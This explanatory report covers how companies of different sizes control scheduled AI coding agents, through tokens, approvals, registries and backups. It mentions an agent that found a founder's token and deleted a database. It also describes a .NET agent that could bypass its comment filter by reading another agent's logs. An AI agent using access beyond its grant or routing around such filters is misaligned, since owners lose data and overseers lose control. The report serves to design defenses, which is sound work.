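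Ramp does not limit how much its staff spend on AI. Austin Ray, a staff engineer, told Anthropic that he and Sengottuvelu contact people whose spending suddenly rises, and help them if the cause is a mistake. This could also reveal a faulty automation, but only an expensive one, so a cheap agent that reads customer data every night would go unnoticed.

Ramp's coding agent, Inspect, opens pull requests under the name of the person who asked for the change. It uses that person's GitHub token, which prevents them from approving the agent's work (ZenML, *Building a Custom Background Coding Agent with Cloud-Based Sandboxes*, 2026). When a schedule starts the session, nobody has asked for the change, so the company has to decide whose name to use. If it uses a shared bot's name, as with Cursor's service accounts, the automation's author may be able to approve the result.

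Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, said in the same interview that one of his routines deletes unused code every day. He also described asking Claude to run a product experiment. Claude writes the code, then schedules a routine to check the experiment the next day and show it to more users. Weeks later, Claude may open another pull request to make the change permanent. Cherny said he "stamped the pull request" and Claude did the rest.

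In this example, the same person requested the experiment and approved its code, so a company with many engineers does not necessarily give those tasks to different people. The approval also came before the agent increased the number of users in the experiment, which affects customers but does not appear in the first pull request. Anthropic may have other checks on such changes. A company copying the arrangement would need to set a maximum number of users in advance or require approval for each increase.

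### Three linked agents in the .NET runtime project

The .NET runtime's agents for failed tests run on schedules, so they are better evidence about triggered agents than Stripe's minions are. The first investigates and reports failures, the second attempts repairs, and the third suggests improvements to the other agents' instructions. Khelifi and colleagues found that the agents pass on work through issues, pull requests and run records rather than starting one another. Maintainers can read all of these too, so one who spots a bad report can correct it before the repair agent's next run.

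According to the workflow file in dotnet/runtime, the project's repository, the first agent runs read-only and all its changes go through GitHub's buffer. The third agent has the same restriction. In May 2026, *Improve ci-failure-scan emission rules and add daily feedback loop with KPI tracker* (kotlarmilos, 2026) proposed limiting the third agent to one open draft pull request at a time. Maintainers who ignored the agent for a week would then come back to one proposal instead of seven.

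The third agent can change how the others behave, so kotlarmilos also filtered the comments it may read by author. An automated reviewer found that the agent could bypass this filter by reading the first agent's logs, which might quote comments the filter was supposed to check. Kotlarmilos then limited the agent to a single table in the logs, but according to the next automated review, even that table might contain quoted text. A comment filter therefore protects an agent only if the same text cannot reach it through another agent's output.

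According to the pull request, a colleague also noticed the first agent running twice a day on a personal fork. Nobody had intended this, but the fork had inherited the workflow along with the code. The first guard still let anyone start the agent by hand on a fork, so Kotlarmilos replaced it with a rule that lets the agent run only in the official repository. A company could have the same problem whenever an engineer copies a repository that contains an automation.

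The dotnet/runtime project is backed by a very large company, but its workflows still depend on a numbered set of personal access tokens for Copilot. A commit in the repository explains that an earlier change mistakenly gave these tokens to the job that creates issues and pull requests. The job failed because the tokens did not have permission to create either, and the maintainers went back to the workflow's own token. If the personal tokens had had broader permissions, the job would have worked and the mistake might have gone unnoticed.

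Maintainers also use Copilot's coding agent on the same repository, but they request each pull request themselves. Microsoft counted 878 of these between May 2025 and March 2026. The project merged 535 and later reversed three of those (0.6%), compared with 33 of 4,251 other merged pull requests (0.8%). The difference is too small to mean much. Maintainers had also chosen tasks they thought the agent could handle, so the result is weak evidence about scheduled repairs, where an agent has to take whatever failed that night.

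Agent instructions for several .NET repositories, reproduced in skills.sh's *ci-analysis*, direct agents to comment on pull requests but never to approve or block them. This clearly reserves approval for people, but only a token that cannot submit approvals would enforce it.

### Amazon's two review rules

After the Cost Explorer interruption, Amazon began requiring peer review for production access. The rule helps guard against mistakes by both engineers and agents.

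News reports in March 2026 described a second rule at Amazon that would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied that AI had caused the incidents that prompted it. The reported rule is therefore weak evidence that AI-written code caused those incidents, though it may still be a reasonable precaution.

A sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes is harder to run than one for production access. At Ramp, Inspect wrote about 75% of merged pull requests by May 2026, so a similar rule there would cover most of the company's work. If a team's two senior engineers had to review the work of eight colleagues who each made five AI-assisted changes a week, they would have 40 changes to review every week, including trivial ones. The rule would also not cover a dangerous change written by hand. For a triggered agent, the company would have to decide whether the author is the person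 who wrote the automation, the person who caused the event or nobody.

### Why small teams find it hard to separate duties

Small teams are most exposed when the person who sets up the agent also controls the company's important accounts. At PocketOS, the founder had created the token that the agent found. A founder's account can usually change billing, production and access settings, so an agent using it can do far more than one using a junior engineer's account in a large company. Some cheaper plans also lack service accounts, which would help limit an agent's access, and audit logs, which would help trace its actions.

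Agents can quickly produce more work than a few people can check. *How we built a background agent to cover 30% of our backlog*, by Dholakia and Jaffer, describes an agent at LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI models. Dholakia and Jaffer are the company's chief executive and technology chief. Three weeks into the project, the agent had 43 open pull requests and 160 closed ones in the company's main repository, or about 68 a week. Two people sharing the reviews equally would each have to read about seven every working day.

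A team of three can still require a second person's approval, as Bashi AI did. One person sets up the agent, and either of the other two can approve its changes. This becomes fragile during holidays, and it is impossible for someone working alone. Auditors use the term "compensating controls" for measures that partly replace a separation of duties. For a triggered agent, a small team could use several:

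- **Remove the permission.** Nobody has to approve a database deletion if the agent's token cannot delete databases. This is the strongest substitute because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.
- **Use two accounts.** The founder can do daily work from an ordinary account and keep a separate one for changing permissions and branch rules. An agent that borrows the ordinary account then cannot switch off its own restrictions.
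- **Add a delay.** A waiting period before release gives the owner time to read a fix that the agent finished at 2 a.m. It does nothing if the owner lets the time run out without looking.
- **Reject some changes automatically.** A fixed rule can refuse any change to workflow files, access settings or data deletion, and leave the owner to make those changes by hand.
- **Pay for an outside reviewer.** A contractor who knows the system could review only the few changes that affect payments or customer records.
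- **Keep a separate backup.** The team can store a copy of its data with another provider, under a credential that no agent can reach, and practise restoring it.

These substitutes mostly limit damage or give someone time to notice it. Only the outside reviewer adds a second person who might see that the owner has misunderstood the problem. The argument for these measures is based on how the systems work, since nobody appears to have compared small teams that use them with small teams that do not.

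### Why large organisations lose track of access

A large organisation has enough people to separate duties, and often a security team to set the rules. It also has roles that have gathered permissions over many years, and accounts whose purpose few people remember. For example, Amazon, which has a great deal of security expertise, described an engineer's role as broader than expected.

Uber described a similar problem with identities. It had about 34,000 employees at the end of 2025, according to Port's *Inside Uber's software factory*. AAIF's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP* reports more than 5,000 engineers, over 1,500 agents active each month and over 10,000 internal services. Uber lets staff outside engineering build agents without writing code, so the people responsible for an agent may have little experience managing credentials.

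*Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) gives an example of losing track of who was responsible for a change. An engineer asked one agent about an alert. That agent called a second to investigate, and the second called a third, which opened a pull request to change the alert's threshold. The pull request showed only the third agent. In other cases, the systems that agents used could identify only a generic service account, so investigators had to piece together partial records to find out who had asked for what.

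Uber now keeps a registry of agents and the machines where they may run. Before one agent calls another, it requests a token from a central service, which checks the registry. The token lasts a few minutes and works only for the next step. It also lists the person and every agent involved so far, so a gateway can decide whether to allow an action based on both the person and the agent.

Uber reports that 99% of token requests finish in under 40 milliseconds, so they would usually add no more than about two seconds even to a run with 50 steps. Several agents predate the system, and Uber was still moving older connections between agents to it in May 2026.

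The example also begins with an engineer. If an alert starts the first agent, the list doesn't start with a person, and an investigator who traces the action back to the automation still has to find its owner. A company with many triggered agents could solve this by recording each automation's owning team in the registry and disabling any automation whose team no longer exists.

Teams can also loosen limits after launch. In June 2026, the pull request *disable AI-credit guardrails* (jonathanpeppers, 2026) turned off the spending limits on two agent workflows in the related .NET for Android project, one of which looks for fixes every night. There may have been a good reason, and a pull request at least leaves a record. But in a company with hundreds of automations, someone has to review such changes together to notice that the limits are disappearing.

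Having more engineers does not guarantee enough reviewers either. The search software company Elastic automated updates to about 500 outside software components, and the resulting pull requests swamped the team that had to review them.

### Surveys do not settle the effect of company size

No published survey appears to soundly compare companies of different sizes on who shares credentials, who approves agents' changes and who owns the automations. Teleport's vendor survey left out small companies, so it cannot be used to compare start-ups with large companies. The surveys by Coder, another vendor, and by Futurum did not measure triggered agents specifically.

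Accounts of individual companies' experiences cannot fill this gap because Stripe and Ramp chose to write about agents that were working well, while PocketOS became known because its agent failed. Comparing them would make large companies look safer than they may be.

### Should controls follow headcount or reach?

One view is that controls should grow with the number of people. In a team of three, everyone may know what the nightly agent does, and anyone can ask its author about a strange pull request, so a registry or an approval committee would add little and take time away from the product. A company of thousands needs records because more people can edit or trigger each automation, authors change jobs too often for anyone to track, and a reviewer may never have met the owner.

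The other view is that controls should depend on what the agent can access. A bad deletion request does the same damage to a database whether the company employs three people or 3,000. Small companies can hold sensitive data and run services that other businesses depend on, as PocketOS did. Bashi AI started enforcing its approval rule because of an audit, not because it had hired more people.

The large companies' practice mostly supports the second view. Stripe drops permission prompts for agents on isolated machines, even though its software handles enormous sums. Uber requires rules at its gateway for the systems it considers high-risk. Sengottuvelu said Ramp looks for tasks where it knows the worst a bug could do and can keep the effects small. He once had an AI model write a large piece of code for Ramp's testing system and deliberately did not read it. Ramp ran the code alongside the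 existing system for a few weeks and compared the results. It could do this because a fault would not have reached customers.

Reach is therefore a better guide than headcount to how strict an agent's controls should be. Headcount matters more for how an organisation implements those controls, because a rule that three people can remember has to become a setting or a record when 3,000 people depend on it. The difficult case is a small team whose agent needs powerful access that the team cannot supervise properly. The team's size does not make that access safer, so the team should narrow the task or have a person do the dangerous part.

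### One overnight automation at three sizes

Suppose an agent starts at 2 a.m. and tries to repair code that failed tests on the main branch. It needs to read the code and the test logs, and something has to create a branch and open a pull request. The agent does not need access to production.

Ready-made examples differ in how much they let an agent do. JetBrains' *Fix CI failures* starts automatically when tests fail and gives the agent's job permission to change code, pull requests and issues. A person has to start Elastic's *PR CI Fixer*, which can only post up to three comments and push a fix to the branch of an existing pull request. A small team that copies the JetBrains example unchanged would give its agent more access than fixing CI failures requires.

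The following arrangement is an illustration, not a description of real companies:

| | 3 people | 30 people | 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The job's own bot account | The job's own bot account | A registered identity for each automation |
| Token | Agent reads code and logs; a separate job may open one draft pull request | The same | The same, issued by a central service for each run |
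| Staging | A rented container with invented data and no production keys | A shared test environment with no production keys | A standard isolated machine that a platform team maintains |
| Approver | Either person who did not set up the agent | An engineer from the team that owns the code | A code owner, plus the security team if permissions change |
| Owner | One engineer, with a named deputy | The team that owns the tests, with one named contact | The product team for the automation, the platform team for the machines |
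| Recovery | Undo the merge; keep a backup with another provider | The same, and the on-call engineer can stop the agent | Automatic reversal of a faulty release, and one switch for every copy of the agent |

The token's permissions are the same at every size because the task is the same. The three-person company does not need a central service for this, since GitHub Agentic Workflows offers the separate job on its free plan. At all three sizes, the narrow token helps only if the agent cannot find a broader one.

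Review work is spread differently in small and large companies. Suppose the small company has one repository and the large one has 300, an agent opens one pull request per repository each night, and each review takes 20 minutes. The large company then needs 300 × 20 = 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours, of review every morning. That is two minutes per employee, compared with almost seven in the company of three. The small team may therefore prefer to run its agent twice a week, while the large company has to ensure that the 100 hours do not fall on a few specialists.

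A fault in shared instructions is more serious in the large company, because all 300 agents could repeat it on the same night. The platform team could try each new version in 10 repositories first, which would protect the other 290 if someone noticed the fault in time. A named contact matters most in the company of 30, which is big enough for people to assume that somebody else is reading the agent's pull requests but may be too small to have a platform team that checks.

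Some of these choices have stronger evidence than others. Hagverdiyev's experiment and the PocketOS deletion both support using a narrow token, and the deletion also shows why a company needs a backup that its agent cannot reach. The limit of one draft comes from the .NET project, and the isolated machine and the registry follow Stripe's and Uber's practice. None of the three has published a comparison with a different arrangement. Bashi AI shows that a team of three can enforce a second approval, but not how many faults this catches. The deputy owner, the named contact and the trial in 10 repositories are precautions based on reasoning alone.
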